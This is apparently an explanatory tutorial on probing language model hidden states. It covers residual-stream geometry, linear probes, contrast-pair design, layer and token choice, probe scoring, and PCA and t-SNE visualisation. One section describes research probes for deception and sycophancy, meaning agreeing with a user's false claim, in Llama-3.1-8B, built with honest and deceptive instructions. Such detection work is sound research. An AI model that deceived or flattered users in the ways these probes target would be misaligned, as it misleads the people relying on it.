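# Probing and visualising the hidden representations of language models: polarity, geometry and cognitive style

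## What hidden states are and what it means to read them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. It represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers, which it revises many times before producing any output. These lists are the model's hidden states, so called because they appear in neither the input nor the output. Probing means trying to find out what they encode, for example whether the numbers differ in some regular way between true and false statements, or between French and English ones. This requires access to the inside of the model, so most of the research uses open-weight models, whose internal parameters are free to download.

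### From a sentence to vectors

Given the sentence "The soup is not hot", the model first splits it into tokens, here one per word, though rarer words break into several. It then looks up each token's vector, an ordered list of numbers, in a table fixed during training. At this point the vector for "hot" is the same whether the text is about soup or a stolen car. Older word-vector models stopped there, with one static vector per word, so they could not distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*).

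Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the layers supply the context. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, in these models only from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the old one:

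new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. In the soup sentence, attention can bring information from "not" and "soup" into the vector at "hot", making it different from the vector at "hot" in "The soup is very hot". The vector at "The" is identical in both sentences because nothing comes before it. After the last layer, the model compares the final token's vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the best matches become the most likely next tokens.

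A hidden state is the residual-stream vector of one token after one layer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use this definition and take the vector at the last token of a text, the only position where attention can draw on every other token. The larger of the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has 36 layers and a 2,880-dimensional residual stream. A five-token text therefore produces 36 × 5 × 2,880 = 518,400 numbers.

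Reading the numbers in a hidden state one at a time would be pointless. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's weight matrices to match, and get exactly the same behaviour, even though every number would be different. Any regularities are more likely to lie along directions that combine many of the numbers.

### Directions, projections and angles

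The geometry is based on one operation, the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. For example, if h = (3, 0, 3) stands in for a hidden state and d = (1, 2, 2) for a direction, their dot product is 3×1 + 0×2 + 3×2 = 9. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so d has length 3 and h has length √18, about 4.24.

Dividing the dot product by the length of d gives the projection of h on d, 9/3 = 3, which is how far h extends along d. Dividing by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, 9/(3 × 4.24) ≈ 0.71, which depends only on the angle between h and d, here 45 degrees. Doubling h to (6, 0, 6) doubles its projection but leaves its cosine similarity unchanged. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

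We can also split h into two parts. The part along d is (1, 2, 2), which in this example equals d, and the remainder is (2, −2, 1), which is at right angles to d. Ablation deletes the part along d and continues running the model with the remainder. Steering adds a multiple of d to h. All the linear combinations of (1, 2, 2) and (2, −2, 1) form a plane, which is an example of a subspace.

The angle between two vectors depends on how each coordinate is scaled. The vectors (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, −2) are at right angles. If the first entry of every vector in the space is doubled, they become (2, 2, 2) and (4, 1, −2), with a cosine of 0.38. The model's last step multiplies the final hidden state with the vocabulary vectors, so doubling the first entry on one side and halving it on the other would change the angles but leave every prediction the same. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear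 Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, conclude that training does not single out one correct way of measuring angles there, so researchers have to choose one.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. The term comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who suggested thinking of probes as thermometers placed at many points in a network. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

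score = w · h + b

and squashes the score into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights w and the offset b are all that the probe learns. With w = (1, 2, 2) and b = −6, the hidden state (3, 0, 3) scores 3, a probability of about 0.95, while (1, 1, 0) scores −3 and comes out at 0.05. A linear probe is thus a direction with a threshold on it, and apart from scale its score is a projection. There are several ways of fitting w, and they do not give the same direction.

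Alain and Bengio studied image classifiers rather than language models. They fitted a probe at each stage of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, and the probe's error fell at almost every stage, from 0.99 on the raw input to 0.31 after the last block. A later layer cannot contain more information about the photograph than the pixels do, so they explain the fall by saying that a probe measures how easily the information can be extracted. They illustrate this with a picture of a lion next to the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes hold more information, but a person can recognise the lion only from the picture.

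The method soon spread to language. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes training a classifier to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations. The results can depend heavily on how the property is defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Nanda and colleagues, in 2023, probed a small model trained only on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The model's representations contained the information about the board, but under a different description from the one the researchers first tried. A failed linear probe therefore shows only that one particular label is not linearly readable at one particular place in the model.

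### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual explanation for why something as crude as a weighted sum works is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions. It goes back to static word vectors, where taking "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest neighbour is "queen". Success on such analogies depended on the test. Lee and colleagues report that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one collection and under 30% in a larger one. They also counted new papers that use the hypothesis by name, and found two in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

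Park and colleagues separate three claims that much of that literature conflates. The measurement claim is that a linear probe can read a concept from the hidden states. The second claim concerns counterfactual pairs, such as "king" and "queen", which differ only in that concept, and holds that the difference vectors of all such pairs point the same way. The intervention claim is that adding the right vector changes the concept in the model's output without changing unrelated ones.

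They looked for all three in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For 26 of 27 concepts, word pairs lined up with a common direction far better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The French-to-Spanish direction, built from pairs of single words, separated French passages from Spanish ones in Wikipedia, while the male–female direction did not. To test intervention, they added increasing multiples of a male-to-female vector to the hidden state for the text "Long live the", whose most likely next word was "king". At the smallest multiple, "queen" became the most likely next word, and at the largest, "king" was no longer in the top five.

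At the very end of the model there is a mathematical reason for the claims to hang together. Write λ for the final hidden state and γ for a word's vocabulary vector. The model makes the probability of a word proportional to exp(λ · γ), so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The difference between the pair is the weight vector of a linear probe. Park and colleagues convert it into a steering vector by multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the vocabulary vectors. This amounts to choosing a geometry in which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. So even where the theory unites reading and steering, the two generally use different vectors.

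The proof covers only the final layer, but most probing is done in the middle layers, where Lee and colleagues find that experiments give the clearest results, for reasons nobody has explained. The right angles are also weaker evidence than they seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that they appear practically everywhere, including where they should not, and in thousands of dimensions even random vectors are nearly at right angles.

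Whether the hypothesis is true depends on the version. The strong version, that every feature is a single direction, is false because some models represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes at least two directions. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues propose fixing the model, layer, concept and data, then testing whether a linear map predicts the concept within a stated error. This claim is narrower, and an experiment can refute it. The hypothesis also doesn't limit a model to one concept per dimension. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if each feature must be readable by a linear map.

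### Why reading a concept does not mean being able to change it

A successful probe establishes the measurement claim. It is tempting to go straight from there to intervention, and the step does not follow.

A probe can pick up concepts that correlate with its target. If the French texts in a training set are mostly about men, a probe for French will pick up some masculinity, as Park and colleagues note, and steering along it will shift both. Even with perfectly balanced examples, the direction that best separates two groups can differ from the direction between their averages. Suppose the average hidden states of true and false statements differ by (1, 1, 0), while within each group the variance is four times as large along the first entry as along the others. Dividing each entry of the difference by its variance gives the direction that best separates the groups, (0.25, 1, 0). This helps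 detection by giving less weight to the noisy first entry.

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether this matters in practice, using true and false answers to questions, and positive and negative Yelp reviews. In three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, they built a series of directions ranging from the variance-adjusted kind to the plain difference of averages, and compared them when each disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing was.

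*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes the mismatch between steering vectors and probes more abstractly. If we double the first entry of every hidden state, we must also double the first entry of a steering vector to keep its effect the same, but halve the first weight of a probe to keep its score the same. Steering vectors and probes are therefore different kinds of mathematical object, even though they have the same number of entries.

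A probe's success does not show that the rest of the model uses what the probe found. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe in the model Gemma-2-9B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states into thousands of components. Of the 16 components most aligned with the probe, only two were also among the 16 that most affected the model's true-or-false answer. Removing components that ranked high for both alignment and effect flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers. Removing the same number that ranked high only for alignment flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The probe's direction therefore contained something the model used, along with much that it did not. The gap between reading and steering was starker in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), where a linear map recovered the truth of a statement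 perfectly but small pushes along the fitted direction had no effect in two arms of the experiment. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar gap for failures on medical questions, and cites work that found the reverse, in which steering worked without a readable concept.

The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why the stream's additive structure does not guarantee that adding a vector will have a predictable effect. Adding a vector at layer 10 changes the input to every later layer, and each layer computes its own contribution from that altered state through nonlinear functions. Steering often works anyway, but this is an experimental finding about particular models, and each new direction needs its own test.

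### Three things called polarity

Much of this research concerns opposites, and the literature uses the word "polarity" for at least three kinds. In grammar, polarity is the difference between affirmative and negated statements. In work on sentiment, it is the difference between good and bad. More loosely, it can mean any scale with two ends, such as soft and hard.

The looser sense has a long history in psychology. In the 1950s Charles Osgood asked people to rate concepts such as "dictator" on scales between opposites like kind and cruel. As Millière recounts, three dimensions accounted for most of the variation in the ratings: evaluation (good to bad), potency (strong to weak) and activity (active to passive). Potency has two opposite poles, but neither is the good one.

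Truth is separate from all of these. "Paris is not in Germany" is true even though it is negated, and removing the "not" makes it false. Tiwari and colleagues used six sets of factual statements together with their negated versions so that truth and negation could vary independently.

From here on, polarity refers only to whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Valence is how positive or negative a word, feeling or judgement is, and a semantic axis is a direction built from any pairs of opposites. "The soup is not hot" has negative polarity and lies towards the cold end of a semantic axis from cold to hot, while its valence depends on whether the soup is meant to be served hot.

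## Choosing examples, extracting hidden states and fitting a probe

An ordinary computer can fit a linear probe in seconds. The meaning of the resulting direction depends mostly on which texts the researchers chose and which of the model's hidden states they kept. Researchers usually start with a property that has two values, such as happy and sad, and a set of texts for each.

### Writing contrast pairs

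The texts normally come as contrast pairs, two inputs that differ, as far as possible, only in the property of interest. The simplest way to write them is to fill in a template. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), a language model listed 100 subjects for each concept, and each subject went into the same sentence twice, as in "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Subtracting one hidden state from the other cancels the chef, the grammar and the length, but not the words "happy" and "sad". A probe trained on the last token could score perfectly by recognising those two words, so it needs a test on sentences that express the same emotions with different words.

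Another option is to keep the words the same and change what comes before them. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) did this in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* to build a deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B. They took 306 true facts and presented each one twice as the assistant's reply, once after an instruction that called the assistant honest and once after one that called it deceptive. They cut the last five words of every fact, so that the sentence could still have ended in a lie, and kept only the hidden states from the rest of the reply. Including the instruction would have made the task trivial because one version contains the word "deceptive".

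Many properties can't be isolated by changing a single word or instruction. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) uses pairs of freely written sentences on the same topic and in the same register, only one of which expresses the concept. Fourteen language models from five companies produced candidate pairs, and a pair was kept only if every model that contributed to it agreed on the label. This left about 250 pairs per concept. Requiring agreement removes ambiguous examples, but it can't remove errors that all the models share.

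The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. Bajwa and Poesio also studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false claim. If all the honest replies had contradicted the user, a probe that detected only agreement would have looked like a sycophancy probe. They therefore made 29% of the honest replies agree with users who were right. They did not measure how well their probes separate sycophantic from honest agreement, so the scores may still partly reflect agreement in general.

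*AutoLexSteer* (2026) describes an automatic pipeline that filters 500 candidate paired word lists down to about 130. One of its filters drops any pair that a linear probe on the model's hidden states fails to separate well. This makes sense when the goal is a working steering vector, but in a study of whether a concept is linearly readable, it would remove evidence that the concept is not.

### Balancing topics and deciding how many examples to use

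Pairs are never perfectly matched, and any leftover difference between the two sides ends up in the direction. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately skewed a dataset by drawing about 90% of the examples from one cluster of topics. They then computed a direction for each of ten concepts from the class averages. The cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.85, so the supposed concept direction mostly represented topic. Steering with these directions scored 46% lower than steering with directions from a balanced set. Removing the part along the topic direction brought the score back to the balanced level, which confirms that topic caused the drop.

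Sometimes the labels can be defined so that superficial features of the answers don't predict them. A probe for whether a model's answer is correct can rely on length or phrasing, because wrong answers tend to differ in both. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, put the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was appropriate. A correct answer followed by "True" and a wrong answer followed by "False" are positive examples, and the other two combinations are negative. When all four are equally common, neither the answer nor the added word predicts the label by itself.

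They trained these probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two others, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The usual measure for such comparisons is AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on the new labels scored higher than probes trained on ordinary correct-or-incorrect labels in five of the six tests, for example 0.74 against 0.65 for Gemma-2-2B on one question set. On the original questions, the probes trained on ordinary labels did better for two of the three models, which is what we would expect if they relied on quirks of that dataset. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain all of the difference.

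The number of examples a probe needs depends on how varied the property is. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations, mainly with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3. When the data was generated with detailed prompts, probes for high-stakes situations stopped improving at 110 to 170 examples, while probes for whether a reply followed the user's instruction needed at least 350. Within a single kind of conversation, the concepts were about equally easy, and about 7 to 11 examples were enough for half the achievable gain. But a high-stakes probe trained on one kind of conversation scored 0.98 on the others, while an instruction probe scored only 0.80. For a concept like instruction following, it therefore helps to spread a fixed number of examples over many kinds of conversation.

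### Running the model and choosing a token

The probe needs one vector per text, so the researcher either uses one token's hidden state or pools several, usually by averaging. The last token is the obvious choice because it is the only one whose attention can draw on the whole text. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues for averaging because each hidden state holds only a compressed and filtered version of the earlier text, so pooling may recover information that no single position keeps.

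The last token has done better than averaging over tokens in several recent comparisons. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from genuine ones in Twitter and Reddit posts, using Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. In early layers, a difference-of-means direction scored about 0.60 to 0.65 with either the last token or the average. In deeper layers, the last token reached about 0.8 and averaging generally scored lower. Results from averaging also varied erratically from layer to layer on the Reddit posts, which are longer. In *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models* (2026), the last token beat averaging by 0.04 to 0.24 at detecting false answers in four models.

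Averaging over tokens sometimes works as well as using the last token, or better. Sadeghi and Becker found the last token slightly better for the truth of short answers, but averaging was ahead by about 0.01 for the sentiment of Yelp reviews, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. One explanation is that sentiment runs through a whole review, whereas an answer becomes true or false at a particular point. Bajwa and Poesio's results fit this explanation. On real conversations, their best high-stakes probe averaged over tokens and scored 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the last token. For sycophancy, the last token worked better because the replies followed a template in which the decisive word came near the end.

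Max pooling scores every token and keeps the highest score, which suits a signal that appears in only a few words. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), max pooling worked best for social and governance topics, while the last token worked best for environmental ones. Max pooling did badly in Sadeghi and Becker's tests, losing up to 0.10, probably because they fitted the direction on last tokens and then applied it to all the others. Attention pooling learns from the training data how much weight to give each token. It can find a decisive word automatically, but it has more parameters to fit.

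A reasonable default is to use the last token's hidden state for short texts whose meaning is settled by the end, and to average over tokens for properties spread over a long passage. Either way, it helps to leave out tokens that can't carry the property, such as the markers that chat templates put around every message. These markers made up 53% of the tokens in Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes training data and were the same in both classes, so the researchers excluded them to avoid diluting the average.

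### Choosing a layer

Researchers usually fit a probe at every layer, or at a sample of layers, and compare the scores. Sadeghi and Becker fitted probes at ten depths in three models. For truthfulness in Gemma-3-12B, the best probe scored 0.82 an eighth of the way through the model, 0.97 halfway, and 0.95 seven-eighths of the way. In all three models, the scores for a given concept varied by at most 0.04 from three-eighths of the depth onwards, so the exact layer matters little as long as it isn't an early one.

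The best depth varies with the property. Using their selection procedure, Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 of 32 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. They suggest that more complex properties take more layers to compute, which is plausible, but three behaviours in one model are weak evidence. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found that scientific topics became easier to separate in deeper layers across 11 models.

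Trying 32 layers and reporting the best test score would overstate the probe's performance, since one layer will score highest partly by luck. Researchers can instead choose the layer by cross-validation on the training data. They split the data into, for example, five parts, train on four, score the probe on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for scoring. Both members of a contrast pair have to stay in the same part, so that the probe is never trained on one and scored on the other.

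### Centring and scaling

Centring means subtracting the average training hidden state from every vector. It makes no essential difference to a linear probe with an offset, because the offset can absorb it. Scaling means dividing each entry by its standard deviation. It matters for any method that penalises large weights, because an entry with tiny values needs a large weight to influence the prediction. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, the typical length of a hidden state varied from about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B and 40 in Qwen3.5-9B to 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B.

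The averages and standard deviations must come from the training data alone, and the same values are then used to scale the test data. Dividing each of the probe's weights by the standard deviation of the matching hidden-state entry undoes the scaling and gives the probe's direction in the model's own coordinates.

### Four ways to get a direction

Let h₁, h₂, … be the training hidden states and let yᵢ be +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. The simplest direction is the difference between the class means:

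w = μ₊ − μ₋

It involves no fitting and has no settings to tune. With contrast pairs it equals the average of the differences within pairs.

Logistic regression looks for the weights and offset that make the labels most probable. It minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · hᵢ + b))) + λ|w|²

An example far on the correct side adds almost nothing to this sum, while one on the wrong side adds a lot, so the result depends mainly on the difficult examples. The second term penalises long weight vectors. Hidden states often have more entries than there are examples, so some direction will usually separate the training examples perfectly, and without the penalty the weights would grow without limit.

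Least squares treats the labels as numbers to predict and minimises

Σ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)²

This also works when the target really is a number. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), it serves to predict the positions of objects that a text describes. For two classes, the solution has a simple form. Write Σ for the covariance matrix within the classes, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Then, apart from its length,

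w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

This is the direction that separates the classes most, relative to the spread within each class. It is called Fisher's linear discriminant, and the method based on it is called linear discriminant analysis (LDA).

The fourth method starts from the differences within pairs, dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻, and takes their first principal component, the line along which they are largest overall. It is the w of length 1 that maximises

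Σ (w · dᵢ)²

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes this as the standard recipe of representation engineering, a family of methods for reading and controlling concepts in a model. Standard software centres the data first, which removes the shift one is looking for if every difference runs from negative to positive. Reversing half of the pairs avoids this. The component's sign is also arbitrary, so one has to use the labels to decide which end is positive. If the pairs differ strongly in something else, such as length, the first component may capture that difference instead.

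The trained classifiers' directions are closer to each other than to the difference of means. Yao and colleagues compared logistic regression with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible gap. The cosine similarity between the two directions was close to 1. The similarity between either direction and the difference of means was mostly below 0.7 on the Twitter data and about 0.5 on the Reddit data.

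### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states had only two entries. The positive class has its mean at (1, 0) and the negative class at (−1, 0), and the classes are equally common. Within each class, both entries follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9.

The difference of means is (2, 0), so this probe uses only the first entry and classifies an example as positive when that entry is above zero. For positive examples, the first entry has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so it is above zero 84% of the time. By symmetry, the probe also classifies about 84% of the negative examples correctly.

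The second entry averages zero in both classes, but it reveals the noise in the first entry. For example, the difference of means classifies the point (0.5, 1.5) as positive. If the point came from the positive class, its deviations from the class mean would be −0.5 and 1.5, and deviations that far apart are very rare when the correlation is 0.9. If it came from the negative class, they would be 1.5 and 1.5, which is quite ordinary, so the point is almost certainly negative.

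The covariance correction builds this reasoning into the weights. The covariance matrix has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1), divided by 0.19. Multiplying the inverse by (2, 0) gives weights proportional to (1, −0.9). The point's score is now 0.5 − 0.9 × 1.5 = −0.85, correctly negative.

On the new score, the class means are still at 1 and −1, but the variance within each class has dropped to

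1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

The standard deviation is therefore 0.44, and each mean lies 2.29 standard deviations from the threshold instead of 1, so accuracy rises from 84% to 99%. The angle between (1, 0) and (1, −0.9) is 42 degrees (its cosine is 1/√1.81, or 0.74).

So correlation alone can turn the best classifier away from the direction along which the classes differ, as unequal variances did in the earlier example of true and false statements. The weight on the second entry only cancels noise. Multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance matrix removes that weight and gives (0.19, 0), which points along the difference again. Sadeghi and Becker take this conversion from brain imaging, where researchers also need to distinguish the weights that detect a signal from the pattern it produces.

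Both variances were already 1, so standardising the entries would not have helped, and the gain came entirely from the correlation. Correlations matter in real models too. When Bhandari and colleagues adjusted only for the variance of each entry, their linear probes scored between 0.52 and 0.65 on validation data, compared with 0.61 to 0.77 when they included the correlations. In Sadeghi and Becker's three models, the best covariance-adjusted direction reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means.

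With thousands of entries, the difficulty is estimating the covariance matrix. For 4,096 entries it contains more than eight million separate numbers, and with fewer examples than entries it has no inverse at all. The standard solution, called shrinkage, adds a constant to the diagonal before inverting:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

A very large λ reduces the probe to the difference of means, while a small one applies the correction at nearly full strength. Sadeghi and Becker generally got the best detection with λ close to the average variance of an entry. Shrinkage can still be needed when there are more examples than entries. Bhandari and colleagues calculate that with 20,000 examples and 3,072 entries, if the true variance were 1 in every direction, the estimates would range from 0.37 to 1.94. The inverse then gives too much weight to the directions whose variance was underestimated. They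 had over a million examples for that model, and using all of them raised AUROC by 0.05.

The difference of means can still help on unfamiliar data, because it ignores correlations and so cannot overfit them. When Bhandari and colleagues moved from trivia to questions about obscure entities, it scored 0.67 for one model, Qwen2.5-3B, better than logistic regression, LDA or a neural network. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests on new data, it was also the best detector of sycophancy, though logistic regression was better at detecting high stakes.

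### Scoring the probe

The final score has to come from held-out examples, not used to fit the probe or to choose the layer and other settings. Related examples need to stay together in this split too. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness data has about seven answers to each question, so they split it by question.

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly. It depends on the threshold, the score above which an example counts as positive. Suppose the texts in the worked example came from a new source that lowered every first entry by 2. With its threshold still at zero, the difference of means would miss most of the positives, and its accuracy would drop from 84% to 58%. The order of the examples would not change, so the AUROC would stay at 0.92. This is why comparisons between methods or datasets mostly use AUROC. If a probe has a high AUROC but a low accuracy, changing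 the threshold is often enough to fix it.

Anyone using the probe has to set that threshold, and AUROC gives little indication of how well the probe will then work when positives are rare. Suppose one conversation in a hundred is harmful. A probe that labels everything harmless is 99% accurate but detects none of the harmful conversations. If a probe correctly classified about 84% of the harmful conversations and 84% of the harmless ones, 95% of its alarms would be false, because there are so many more harmless conversations. Even at 99% for both, about half of the alarms would be false.

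A good held-out score shows that the labels can be predicted from the hidden states. Researchers use control tasks and other checks to examine whether the probe succeeds because of the intended property.

### When a nonlinear probe is worth trying

A linear probe can fail to detect information that is present in the hidden states. For example, texts with some property might have projections near 0 along a certain direction, while texts without it have projections near −2 or 2. No single threshold on the projection separates the two groups, but a threshold on its square does. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or more nonlinear layers, can learn such a rule without its form being specified in advance.

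The extra flexibility requires more data. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compares linear probes and MLPs for predicting misconceptions. With 565 examples, the MLP did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons. On another dataset with 15,384 examples, it did better in all 12, though never by more than about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer) tests probes for attributes such as gender and ethnicity on eight datasets and many models. Linear probes were slightly better overall, but the MLP had a consistent advantage on the largest dataset, and that advantage carried over to other datasets.

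The evidence conflicts on whether detecting factual correctness requires a nonlinear probe. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), projecting on the plain difference of means gives an AUROC of 0.83, LDA with shrinkage 0.92 and penalised logistic regression 0.95. On this account, much of the apparent need for nonlinear probes comes from badly estimated covariances. Bhandari and colleagues tested this by giving LDA between 600,000 and 1.2 million examples, enough to make the estimation error small. Their MLP still outperformed LDA by 0.05 to 0.10.

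Their labels may explain part of that gap. The label depends on whether the answer's correctness matches the added word, so neither fact predicts it alone. A linear probe can read the label only if the language model has already computed whether the two match. An MLP could read correctness from one direction and the word from another, then compare them. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which means correctness itself could still be represented linearly in their models.

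A sensible start is to fit a well-regularised linear probe, then an MLP on the same data. If the MLP is still more accurate with plenty of examples and on a second dataset, nonlinear structure is a serious possibility. Before comparing the two, it helps to subtract the accuracy each probe achieves on random labels, as *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) does, because an MLP is also better at memorising those.

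### When one direction is too few

A probe needs several directions to capture some properties. If the average hidden states of three classes form a triangle, no single direction preserves all the differences between them, so the probe needs at least two. In other cases, a yes-or-no label covers several different things, but a probe with one direction may be accurate enough that researchers don't notice.

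For example, Yao and colleagues fitted directions for rhetorical questions on Twitter and on Reddit, then applied each dataset's directions to the other. The AUROC was still around 0.7 to 0.8, even though the directions from the two datasets differed, with a cosine similarity of typically only 0.2 to 0.4. When both were used to rank the same posts, their top fifths had little in common. Of all the posts in either top fifth, often fewer than 20% were in both.

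Reading the top-ranked Reddit posts showed why. The Reddit direction gave high scores to long arguments that used rhetorical questions to introduce each new step, whereas the Twitter direction gave them to short outbursts such as "Wait, what?". The second-ranked Twitter post contained genuine requests for information that sounded indignant. The two probes had picked out different things under the same label, which their respectable AUROC scores did not reveal.

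The number of directions a property needs is harder to determine. Bhandari and colleagues reduced the 2,304-dimensional hidden states of Gemma-2-2B to the directions with the most variance and retrained their MLP on those. With 32 directions, the MLP kept 82% of its above-chance performance on the trivia questions it was trained for, but only 26% on questions about obscure entities, which needed about 256 directions. The directions with the most variance aren't necessarily the most informative, so this doesn't mean that correctness has 256 dimensions. In the two-dimensional example, the best direction, (1, −0.9), is within three degrees of the direction in which each class varies least.

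## Drawing hidden states: projections, clusters and paths

To draw hidden states with thousands of entries, researchers need a rule that reduces each state to two numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the two directions along which the data vary most. Two other popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. Researchers can also choose the axes in advance, for example two probe directions. The same hidden states can look like a shapeless cloud under one rule and separate clusters under another, so readers need to know the rule to interpret the picture.

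### Principal component analysis

PCA subtracts the average vector from every point, then finds the direction along which the centred points have the largest variance. This direction is the first component, and each later component is the direction with the most variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

Suppose two true statements have the hidden states (9, 7) and (3, 1), and two false ones have (7, 9) and (1, 3). The average of all four is (5, 5). Subtracting it leaves (4, 2) and (−2, −4) for the true statements and (2, 4) and (−4, −2) for the false ones. The average square of the first entry is (16 + 4 + 4 + 16)/4 = 10, and it is also 10 for the second. The average product of the two entries is 8. The covariance matrix therefore has rows (10, 8) and (8, 10).

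Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (18, 18), which is 18 times the same vector. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), which is twice the same vector. These two directions are the principal components, with variances of 18 and 2. The first component explains 18/20, or 90%, of the variance.

A plot of the first component alone would not show which statements are true. One true and one false statement both fall at 6/√2 = 4.24, and the other two both fall at −4.24. The second component separates true from false perfectly, though it accounts for only 10% of the variance. PCA doesn't use the labels, so its first component need not reflect the property a researcher is studying.

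With real hidden states, the first two components often explain much less than 90% of the variance. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia into 768-dimensional vectors. The first two components explained 6.6% of the variance, and the plot was a fuzzy cloud. That is far more than the 0.26% that two directions would explain if the variance were equal in all 768, but the average squared distance between two paragraphs is about 15 times larger in the full space than in the plot.

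A PCA projection can shorten distances between points but never lengthen them, so two groups with a clear gap between them in the plot are also separated in the full space. Groups that overlap in the plot may still be far apart along components the plot leaves out. A low share of explained variance therefore weakens conclusions from overlap much more than conclusions from separation.

A plot can still be meaningful when its components explain a small share of the variance. De Bodt and colleagues also plotted the genomes of 3,450 people using two components that explained 5.8% of the variance. The ends of the plot still corresponded to African, South Asian, East Asian and European ancestry, and some groups that overlapped in the plot separated along the third component.

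### How t-SNE and UMAP work

t-SNE gives up on preserving distances in general and concentrates on neighbours. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the procedure. It first turns the distances d from each point i into probabilities, which are high for near points and practically zero for far ones:

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²)

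The width σᵢ differs from point to point. The user sets the perplexity, which is roughly how many neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm adjusts every σᵢ to match. It then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and rescales the result to get one value p(i,j) for each pair.

Next, it places the points on a plane and computes a similar value for every pair from their distance e on the plane:

q(i,j) = [1 / (1 + e(i,j)²)] / (the sum of this term over all pairs)

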